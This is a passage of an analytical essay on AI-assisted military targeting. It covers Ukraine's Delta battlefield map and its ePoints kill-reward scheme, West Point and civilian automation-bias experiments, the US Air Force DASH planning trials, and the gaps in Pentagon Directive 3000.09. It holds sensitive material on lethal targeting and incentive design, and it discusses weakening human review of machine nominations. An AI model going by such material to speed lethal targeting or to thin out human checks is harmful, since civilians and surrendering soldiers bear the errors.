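*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) describes a command post on the eastern front where software draws coloured frames on live drone video. Green marks Russian equipment, blue marks Ukrainian forces, and orange appears when the two are hard to tell apart. One frame turned red to show a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map that every nearby unit could see. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. When the first missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units so they could try.

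In 2014 the volunteer group Aerorosvidka was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine. Its reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire, so the group built a shared map, which became Delta. The army resisted Delta for years but had made it the standard battlefield system by summer 2025. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* lists drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units among Delta's sources, and notes that what users can see depends on their level of command.

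In Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US military's assistance group for Ukraine, describes how a single sighting can lead to an attack. An operator watches 30 video feeds selected from many more. A detection program called Avengers flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video. The operator looks at it, classifies it only as far as the picture allows (perhaps "car", "howitzer" or "unknown") and publishes it to the map. Any crew able to hit the vehicle can then attack at once, because the local commander has already delegated the authority to do so.

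A person therefore checks the identification before anyone attacks, though the attacking crew may be relying on the same short video clip as the operator. Delta makes it easy for a crew to check further by opening the evidence behind a marker or asking the people who made the sighting whether the vehicle is still moving. Andreasen gives no figures for how often crews do this, and he is arguing that the US Army should buy Delta.

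Ukraine's Defence Ministry has published one performance figure for Avengers, which sources report differently. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gives it as 70 per cent accuracy, with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. Andreasen reports that Avengers finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. If he is right, it misses three in ten of these, and the figure covers neither false positives nor anything too well hidden to be visible.

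### Where the saved minutes came from

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now come after three to five. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies the newer figure to drone strikes, but the officer was talking about artillery. His figure is an estimate, not a measured average for the whole army.

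Much of the saving probably came from removing the radio relay, which never gave anyone a better view of the target. A shorter delay can even make an identification more reliable, because the picture has less time to go out of date. Suppose that something important at the target's location changes once every 20 minutes on average, at random. The vehicle might leave, for example, or a civilian car might stop beside it. If t is the delay in minutes, then

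chance of at least one change before the attack = 1 − e^(−t/20).

This is about 63 per cent for a delay of 20 minutes and 18 per cent for a delay of four.

But a four-minute cycle also limits the time for review. If sending the report and aiming the gun take three minutes, one minute remains for checking, whatever the rules require. The reported times do not separate checking from the other work, so they cannot show whether officers now spend less time checking.

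### A price for each kind of target

The points scheme, officially Army of Drones Bonus but usually called ePoints, began in August 2024. A unit uploads video of a hit, and analysts in Kyiv decide whether it counts. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game, with points and prizes* (2026). The unit then spends its points in an online government store, Brave1 Market, and the Defence Ministry pays the manufacturers. Units ordered about $1 billion of equipment in the store's first year, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

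The analysts in Kyiv have time stamps and several videos, and they don't have to decide while a drone is in the air, so they can check a target more carefully than the crew could. But because they check it after the attack, refusing points for a destroyed civilian van cannot save the people who were in it.

The table shows values that journalists reported in 2025. The Washington Post reported in May 2026 that the government now keeps them secret.

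| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Russian soldier killed | 12 (originally 2, then 6) |
| Russian soldier wounded | 8 |
| Russian soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Russian drone pilot killed | 25 |
| Tank damaged | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50, later up to 70 |

Most of these figures come from Barker (2025), *Ukraine has gamified its war effort*, and the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Both report 40 points for a tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported only eight in August, which may reflect a brief change or a mistake.

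The government has changed the values as the Russian army changed its tactics. Russia pulled its tanks back from the front because drones were destroying them so quickly, and sent soldiers forward in ones, twos and threes, on foot or on motorbikes. The government responded by raising the value of a killed soldier sixfold. According to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026), the Defence Ministry planned in January 2026 to make points also depend on distance, to encourage attacks on supply lines and drone crews. In April it announced that a drone pilot was worth twice as much as an infantryman, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Minister* (2026). That was already roughly the ratio in 2025, so the announcement changed little unless the value of an infantryman had risen since.

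Some changes to the points system reward the method of attack as well as the target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* describes a points multiplier for innovative uses of drones and other unmanned systems. In December 2026 the ministry began giving short-range air-defence units five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered drone as for a propeller-driven one. Air-defence crews have always ranked threats, but this ranking also serves to introduce equipment. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones* quotes the ministry as saying that it made the change partly because it wanted units to make good use of new interceptors.

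In US doctrine a commander ranks the types of target, but in Ukraine ministers set part of that ranking through a points system. The cabinet agrees how many points units earn for each type of target, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025), and the points reward units for following the ranking. Commanders can overrule it. Yuriy Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone regiment, told the newspaper that his crews sometimes had orders to destroy low-scoring targets because a battle required it.

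This arrangement works best when the ministry and the generals want the same things. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped to devise the scheme and later became defence minister, left the ministry in July 2026. *Zelenskyy appoints head of Ukraine's intelligence service as acting defense minister* (Teslova, 2026) reports that President Zelensky acknowledged at the time that there had been tensions between the ministry and the General Staff. It does not link those tensions to the points scheme.

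### How a value changes the order

A simple way to rank targets is to multiply the value of each by the chance that an attack on it will succeed. If v is the value and p is the chance, then

score = v × p,

which is the average value gained per attack. The following figures are for two abstract targets, A and B.

| Case | Value | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
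| Target B | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Target B, after someone raises its value | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Target A, if it becomes harder to hit | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

At first A comes before B. If someone raises B's value from 12 to 20, the order reverses, although neither target has moved or become easier to hit. Any value above 15 has the same effect. The order also reverses if B's value stays at 12 but smoke or cover reduces the chance of hitting A to 0.2.

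An officer who sees only a list with B at the top cannot tell which of these things happened. The difference matters because people can check the chance of success against results, provided they also record the attacks that failed. B's value of 20 is a commander's or a minister's judgement about what the army needs, which no such record can establish, but on a screen it looks as exact as the measured chance of success.

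The person who approves the attack on B normally considers whether B is a lawful target and whether it has been identified correctly. That person can check both carefully without learning that A existed, or that a different value would have put A first. If only one drone is available and A drives away, A escapes because of a ranking that nobody reviewed. An army can therefore use up its drones on less important targets even if every approval is correct.

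The score also has no term for the chance that the software has misidentified B, or for the intelligence the army might gain by watching B for another day. Civilian harm cannot simply be subtracted from the score, because the army must remove from the list any attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, however high it scores.

Ukraine's crews do not have to make this kind of calculation, and the published accounts do not describe software that makes it for them. But a unit trying to earn as many points as possible with a limited number of drones would attack targets in much the same order. Crews learn the current values from an online portal, as *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare* (Harbaugh, 2025) describes. This makes the Ukrainian ranking easier for the people following it to question than the one Maven reportedly produces, whose values nobody has published.

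### What the points did to the units

Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, thinks that crews now choose harder targets. She told Business Insider (*Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets*, 2026) that crews could once concentrate on the infantry and tanks in front of them, but now had a reason to attack lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and barracks. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, agreed and said that changing what crews attack was "the whole point of the system".

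Officials' figures are harder to interpret. Fedorov said in April 2026 that raising the points for soldiers had "paid off", and put Russian losses in March at more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). The Guardian had earlier attributed a doubling of Russian casualties between October 2024 and September 2025 partly to the increase from six points to 12.

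The dates make that explanation uncertain. Barker dates the increase to May 2025, but The Kyiv Independent dates it to September, which would have left almost no time for it to affect that month's total. The number of drone units in the competition had also grown from 95 in August to about 400, and Russia was relying more on small groups of infantry, which gave crews more soldiers to attack. As with Maven in Somalia, nobody can observe what the same units would have done without the change.

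Recorded drone hits nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June. Part of that increase is probably real, but the government rewards units for recorded hits, so it should also expect them to file more records.

Some soldiers dislike the competition's effects. One, Dymytro, complained to the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. Delta stores each target's history partly to prevent this kind of waste. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when a crew first saw it, which units had attacked it and how often. But if a damaged tank earns 20 points and a destroyed one 40, a second unit has a reason to attack the same tank even after reading its history. Another attack can be useful, because the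 Russians may be able to repair the tank, but the unit can earn the points whether or not the attack was the best use of its drone.

Low drone prices add to the temptation. In mid-2025 a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points and killing a soldier earned 12, so a crew would gain points on average if more than about one attack in nine succeeded. A crew that cared only about points would therefore have little reason to wait for a clearer picture, although it would earn nothing if the analysts in Kyiv rejected the video. Real crews have other considerations, including the risk of revealing their own position.

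A crew earns eight points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing one. It might therefore earn more by killing a soldier who is already too badly hurt to fight, although the law of armed conflict protects such soldiers. None of the soldiers quoted in these reports describes this happening. Crews earn 120 points for a prisoner, which encourages them to accept surrenders. Officials chose that figure because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange.

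Other accounts suggest that points do not completely control behaviour. A pilot in the Achilles regiment, call sign Red, told Barker that another team had reached an armoured vehicle before his own. His team burned the log raft the vehicle was towing, which earned no points. Harbaugh watched several teams launch drones at the same two Russian soldiers, competing for the kill. But the next night, the commander he was with followed another soldier for four hours without attacking, to see where the man would go, and found an occupied building.

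Fedorov called the scheme "a self-reinforcing cycle" because units that hit more targets receive more drones. This directs equipment to crews who have shown they can use it, but it could leave less for capable units that are on a quiet stretch of the front or whose opponents hide well. Ordinary central supply continues alongside the store and should reduce this disadvantage.

### Approval before the link is lost

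Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target, but some drones can fly the last stretch without it. The pilot selects the target while the picture is still clear, and software then keeps the drone pointed at it. *Ukranian Drones* reports that drones under full human control remain far more common, and that no publicly known drone in this war automates every step of a mission.

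A person has chosen the particular object to attack, so such a drone does not select its own targets as an autonomous weapon does. But that person can judge the target only until the last clear picture. A pilot with a working link can keep looking until the final second and steer away, but once the link is lost, nobody can fulfil the legal duty to call off a mistaken attack.

The gap may be only a few seconds. At the invented rate used earlier, one change every 20 minutes, the chance of a change in ten seconds is less than 1 per cent. That figure is too low for people, because they react to the approaching drone. The Washington Post describes a video in which a Russian soldier notices the drone when it is nearly upon him, throws up his hands and begins to run. The newspaper took his raised hands as panic, but raised hands can also mean surrender, which the law protects. A pilot with live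 video has a moment to judge which it is, while software following a shape would continue in either case.

Software that holds the target can also prevent accidents, since a drone without it may come down somewhere else if it loses contact with its pilot. But Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way. They can follow a target that moves or is partly hidden, and they notice when the software has fixed on the wrong feature. They use the automatic mode mainly when the link is failing, which is also when they are least able to correct it.

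Camouflage causes trouble earlier, while people are still looking for targets. Barker reports that Russian soldiers wear coats that hide their body heat and move under trees, and one of the analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that dug-in artillery was the hardest target. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a perfectly working drone to the wrong place, much as the missiles at Minab hit the building their planners had chosen. He wants units to practise with decoys, outdated tracks and conflicting classifications.

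Manufacturers tend to answer such concerns by saying that a person makes the decision. Twist Robotics, which makes a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, told The Washington Times that its software never fires automatically and that a person must approve every attack. The company's claim does not specify how long before impact that approval comes.

The time between a person's decision to attack and the attack itself may grow as drones begin to work in groups. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes small swarms in which a person decides whether to use lethal force, and the drones then determine which of them attacks first and when. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times. If the drones determine when to attack, the officer may not know how long he has to change his mind.

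## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

None of the wartime cases reliably shows how often people approve wrong nominations, because outsiders have neither a full list of the nominations nor the right answer for each. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and control the advice each participant gets, so they can measure automation bias and algorithm aversion directly, though in conditions much simpler than a war.

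### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Kahn and colleagues, whose paper also contains the disputed account of Aegis and Flight 655, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians came from nine countries, were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. Friendly and enemy aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants did ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The researchers obscured parts of the aircraft, and in harder rounds they could hide one of the three features completely.

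Suppose a cadet compares the wings and tail with the guide and answers "enemy". The cadet then sees on the screen that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as friendly, along with a reminder of the first answer, and must give a final one. In other rounds the advice came from a "human analyst". The researchers described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They randomly assigned the source, the description and the correctness of the advice. In one of the nine conditions, cadets received no advice and could not revise their answers.

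The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. When a feature was hidden, a participant who followed wrong advice might have been making a reasonable guess.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
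| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change the answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, in trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues call the results in the second row "automation bias" and those in the third row "algorithm aversion". The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The two groups had almost the same rate of algorithm aversion.

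### What the percentages count

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials in the table, including those in which the AI's advice was right. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice equally often, so about half of the trials should have had wrong advice. In those trials, people followed the wrong advice 7.8 per cent of the time (20 of about 258 trials) and 18 per cent of the time (143 of about 796).

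These figures are close to the estimates in the last row, which come from a statistical model of the trials with wrong advice. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, experience with AI and attitudes to it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. For a question about targeting, 8.3 per cent is the more useful figure for the cadets, because it estimates how often they changed their answer to match wrong advice.

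Even the 8.3 per cent figure leaves out cases in which a cadet's first answer was already wrong and the cadet kept it when the AI agreed, although a real review would have failed in those cases too.

The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. The researchers defined following advice as changing an answer to match it, so a cadet who answered "enemy", received the correct advice "enemy" and kept the answer would count as having rejected it. The figures appear to include such cases. Four of the nine conditions had AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, including those where it agreed with their first answer, and the paper counts 516.

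If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, about 199 of the 258 correct recommendations only confirmed what they had already chosen. In roughly half of the other 59 or so, about 30, cadets kept a wrong answer against correct advice. The time limit may have made first answers worse than in practice, so this estimate could be well off. Even so, the published 44 and 45 per cent do not measure how often people reject correct advice that contradicts them, and they cannot establish that the two groups are equally averse.

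### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, though they accept that their design cannot prove it. The cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI and were more sceptical of it. The share of cadets who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans was 6.9 percentage points larger than the share who agreed. Among the civilians, the share who agreed was 26.6 points larger than the share who disagreed.

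Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores had no separate effect in the statistical model, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser affected the civilians' answers.

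Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally warrants more trust. But in this experiment the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check. A targeting cell would be in a similar position if a supplier's test results came from different terrain or an earlier version of the model.

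The groups differed in other ways as well. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. All the cadets attended one American academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The civilians took the test in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no technical knowledge and that most people still know little about AI. Their reply is a fair defence of the task but a weaker defence of the comparison of attitudes. Testing the same cadets before and after their training would separate the effect of training from the effects of these other differences.

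The civilians were part of a larger study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), *Bending the automation bias curve*, which tested 9,000 adults. It found that people with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting the algorithm, people with a little were the most likely to over-trust it, and automation bias levelled off among the most experienced. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly, so few participants had much technical knowledge. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI makes a reviewer more careful.

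### Reliable systems and rare errors

Experiments on this problem are much older than today's targeting software. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, warned that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people in a simulated command post, where they matched targets with units that could attack them. Participants decided faster with reliable automation. When the software proposed a wrong decision, their accuracy fell more if the software was usually reliable than if it often failed.

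Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because software that varies also gives people regular reminders to check. It therefore does not establish that every gain in accuracy makes people more careless.

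A plausible reason is that checking a good system seldom reveals an error. Someone who has checked 100 nominations and found them all correct is likely to spend less time on the next. But even if 3 per cent of nominations were wrong, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that the first 100 were all correct. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent. Reviewers therefore cannot easily tell a very good system from a moderately good one by their own experience, particularly if nobody tells them about errors found after an attack.

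More reliable software can still reduce the number of mistakes that get through. If e is the share of nominations that are wrong and c is the share of those that reviewers catch, then

share of all nominations that are wrong and approved = e × (1 − c).

The figures below are invented.

| System | Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
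| Original | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Somewhat better | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| Much better | 20 | 20% | 16 |

The somewhat better system makes half as many errors, but more of them get past the reviewers. The much better system is safer overall, even though its reviewers catch only one error in five. But if it also produced five times as many nominations, the reviewers would approve 80 wrong ones, compared with the 30 they approved before.

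Engineers can fix common mistakes because they see so many examples. The unusual ones that remain, such as mistaking a school inside an old military boundary for a military building, may be the hardest to recognise. A reviewer who has learnt to look for blurred images and mistaken vehicle types may not be in the habit of checking for a mistake like that.

The West Point experiment could not measure this effect because its AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than any system worth fielding. The cadets' figure of 8.3 per cent may be too low for a system that is right 99 times in 100. A realistic test would also need a great many nominations, because errors would be rare. If 1 per cent of nominations are wrong, a trial with 1,000 nominations contains about ten errors. If the reviewers catch five of them, their true rate of catching errors could plausibly lie anywhere from about 19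 to 81 per cent.

### Staff against software in Las Vegas

The US Air Force began a different kind of experiment in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). In this series, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams have about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, such as choosing aircraft and weapons for a target. Military staff then work on simulated problems. A larger version in May 2026, MASH, joined several tools together.

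| Event | Staff without the tools | With software | Quality reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | no figure reported | seven times as fast | no more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | some options not fully workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | about 19 minutes, 48% workable | under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |
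| MASH, May 2026 | one task in 50 to 60 minutes | five or six tasks in that time | no share reported |

The DASH 2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from them that the software produced options 400 times as fast. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (2025), reports 30 times as many options as the human-only teams produced, whereas Claude's figures imply about three times as many. The two counts probably cover different periods.

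General Claude said the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. A planner might easily miss this, because the aircraft, the weapon and the target could each look right on their own.

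Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, was more positive about the same event. He told DefenseScoop that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error", and that two suppliers had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. One change to an algorithm would have raised one supplier's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90. Both officers' accounts can be right, because people's plans also contained errors.

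If one fix would have removed at least 20 of the 30 percentage points in Ohlund's example, then about two thirds of that supplier's faulty options had the same cause. With around 300 solutions to each problem, a planner could compare dozens and find the same fault in many of them. Agreement among options from one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

Checking also uses up some of the time saved. The staff took a little over five minutes for each of their three plans. If an expert needed five minutes to check each of the software's ten, checking them all would take 50 minutes. Checking only the three it ranked highest would take 15, almost as long as the staff needed to write theirs. Human plans need checking too, but the staff who wrote them can explain why they chose a weapon. The software's ranking helps if it puts sound options first, but it could also put a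 faulty one at the top.

### How far the 97 per cent goes

DASH 3 produced the series' best-known result. The official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), describes seven software teams working with American, Canadian and British staff on plans for long-range attacks, moving aircraft between bases and similar problems. The best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable", against 48 per cent for people. The result shows that a machine can beat trained staff on quality as well as speed in some planning tasks, so it is wrong to assume that a human plan is safer.

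In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund acknowledged that the comparison favoured the software in several ways. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them under pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered some of this material, while the tools, which had no military experience either, retained every figure.

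The winning company had also reorganised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. The published time of under a minute does not include that work. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat some of it whenever the intelligence or the commander's orders arrived in a new form.

The 97 per cent figure is for one tool, and the Air Force did not publish comparable results for the others. It judged the plans itself. Neither account includes the number of plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. A plan was "viable" if it would work with the fuel, forces and time available, so the score does not measure whether the target was what the record described. Weather caused the known mistake in DASH 2, but it entered DASH 3 only when organisers announced its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield, so the higher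 score does not establish that the earlier fault had been fixed.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that producing options is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. He also said his team saw no hallucinations. *The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, adds that planners still had to finish the work, citing a participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called the output an "80 percent solution". Nguyen said that good outputs had increased her trust in the system, and Henley reports that trust rose among the staff generally. Nobody reported whether the staff became better at spotting bad outputs.

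MASH tested a longer chain, in which one tool recommended what to do about a target, another chose the means, and a third built the full plan. Errors can compound in such a chain, as they can between adding a name to a list and bombing a house. A person who saw only the last step might not find out where a bad plan had gone wrong.

The claim of five or six tasks in the time of one comes from a captain who took part, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026). He was comparing his team's work with its performance a week earlier, so some of the gain may come from practice. The participants also helped to improve the tools they were evaluating, with the developers seated behind them, which makes their praise less independent. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). ExecutiveGov's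 *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (September 2026) reports that a further DASH event collected data on workload, but it gives no results for speed or accuracy.

### From the experiments to a targeting cell

The West Point experiments tested whether individuals accept wrong advice, while DASH mainly compared plans made by machines and by people. According to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, DASH 2 also compared human-only teams with teams of people and machines, but the published figures describe the options the software generated. They do not include how many faulty options the mixed teams rejected, which a commander who relies on human review would need to know.

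Judging the aircraft before seeing any advice probably also helped the West Point cadets, because it gave them an opinion of their own to defend. An analyst using Maven or Lavender normally starts from the machine's nomination. Someone who has already read "military depot" may look for lorries and pay less attention to a playground. The cadets' low error rate is therefore better evidence for having people record their own judgement first than for having them click "accept" or "reject".

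The experiment also did not test for what Kahn and colleagues call errors of omission, in which software fails to raise an alarm, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The mistake at Minab was of this kind, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale information. A cadet who resists a wrong recommendation might still not check for a problem that the software failed to flag.

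Real reviewers also face pressures that a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce. They may be tired, afraid for their own side's troops, or under orders to produce more targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If an officer approves a wrong nomination because of such a procedure, a test of individual bias would not detect the cause. The DASH participants worked under time pressure, but on simulated problems with no civilians at risk.

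Language models raise a further difficulty because they can explain each recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The advice in the West Point experiment was a single word with a line about testing, so the result may not apply to a fluent paragraph of reasons. Cadets may also differ from experienced officers, who know more about what can go wrong but may have used one system long enough to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing mid-career and senior officers, sergeants and whole teams.

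For a targeting cell, the West Point result supports only the claim that people with some training can resist most wrong advice when they can see the evidence and have already formed a view. DASH supports the claim that software can produce workable plans very quickly once somebody has prepared the problem. Neither gives a rate of missed errors that a commander could apply to a strike list, but armed forces are adopting such tools without one. War on the Rocks reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders within seconds, leaving the choice of targets to people.

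## Rules that require human judgement, and what they leave out

The main US rule on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy that the Pentagon had kept the phrase unchanged and that it was central to the US position in UN talks.

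Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to remove the ambiguity in its wording. US diplomats have defended the wording, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. That is a reasonable point, since a Patriot crew facing twenty incoming missiles cannot study each one, while a crew watching friendly jets return should study each aircraft. But the standard is so open that an officer cannot use it to decide whether 20 seconds is enough to check a name.

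The phrase is also a rule about a weapon's design, which can allow an operator to exercise judgement even if the operator never does. Other parts of the directive deal with the weapon's use. They require the armed services to certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement, and they require anyone who authorises an attack to act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

### Which software the directive covers

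The directive distinguishes autonomous weapon systems, which select their own targets, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous system's software may find and identify potential targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects and time the shot. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so an officer who sent a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model would be leaving the selection to the weapon.

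The tasks that the directive allows semi-autonomous software to perform are close to what Maven does, but the directive applies only to weapon systems. The 2023 version expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) does not list this exclusion, though the addition may only spell out what the directive's title already implied.

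Whether Maven counts as a weapon system is open to argument. The Pentagon's dictionary defines the term as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to function. Maven carries no munitions, and Marines file routine reports with it. But it sends fire orders to the Army's artillery control system once a person approves them, so a broad reading of the definition could cover at least that function. No public account establishes which reading the Pentagon uses.

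| Classification of the software | Must its design allow human judgement under the directive? | Must senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from any weapon system | No | No |
| Part of a semi-autonomous weapon system | Yes | No |
| Part of an autonomous weapon system | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |

The senior review is the directive's strictest control. Three top officials must approve a system before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

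Treating Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would impose other duties, though not that review. Engineers would have to test it under realistic conditions and retest it after changes. The relevant staff would have to be able to audit its data sources, and its screens would have to show clearly which actions the system performs and which the operator must perform. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records. The requirement for clear screens might have prevented that misunderstanding.

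The directive would still fit such a case badly, because it was written mainly to address weapons that malfunction or escape control. It aims to minimise "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. At Minab the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen. Testing the missile would not have exposed the mistake in the target record, even if one can argue that nobody intended to attack a school.

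### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified but unpublished document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. The document says the speed of war and rivals' use of AI might also require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also expands the guidance on reducing civilian harm.

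A chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to use such a system today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The change would matter most when reviewers fall behind. In the earlier example, a cell that could check 1,440 nominations a day received 5,000. If nothing can happen without approval, the other 3,560 wait, but if the software proceeds unless somebody objects, they become attacks that nobody has reviewed.

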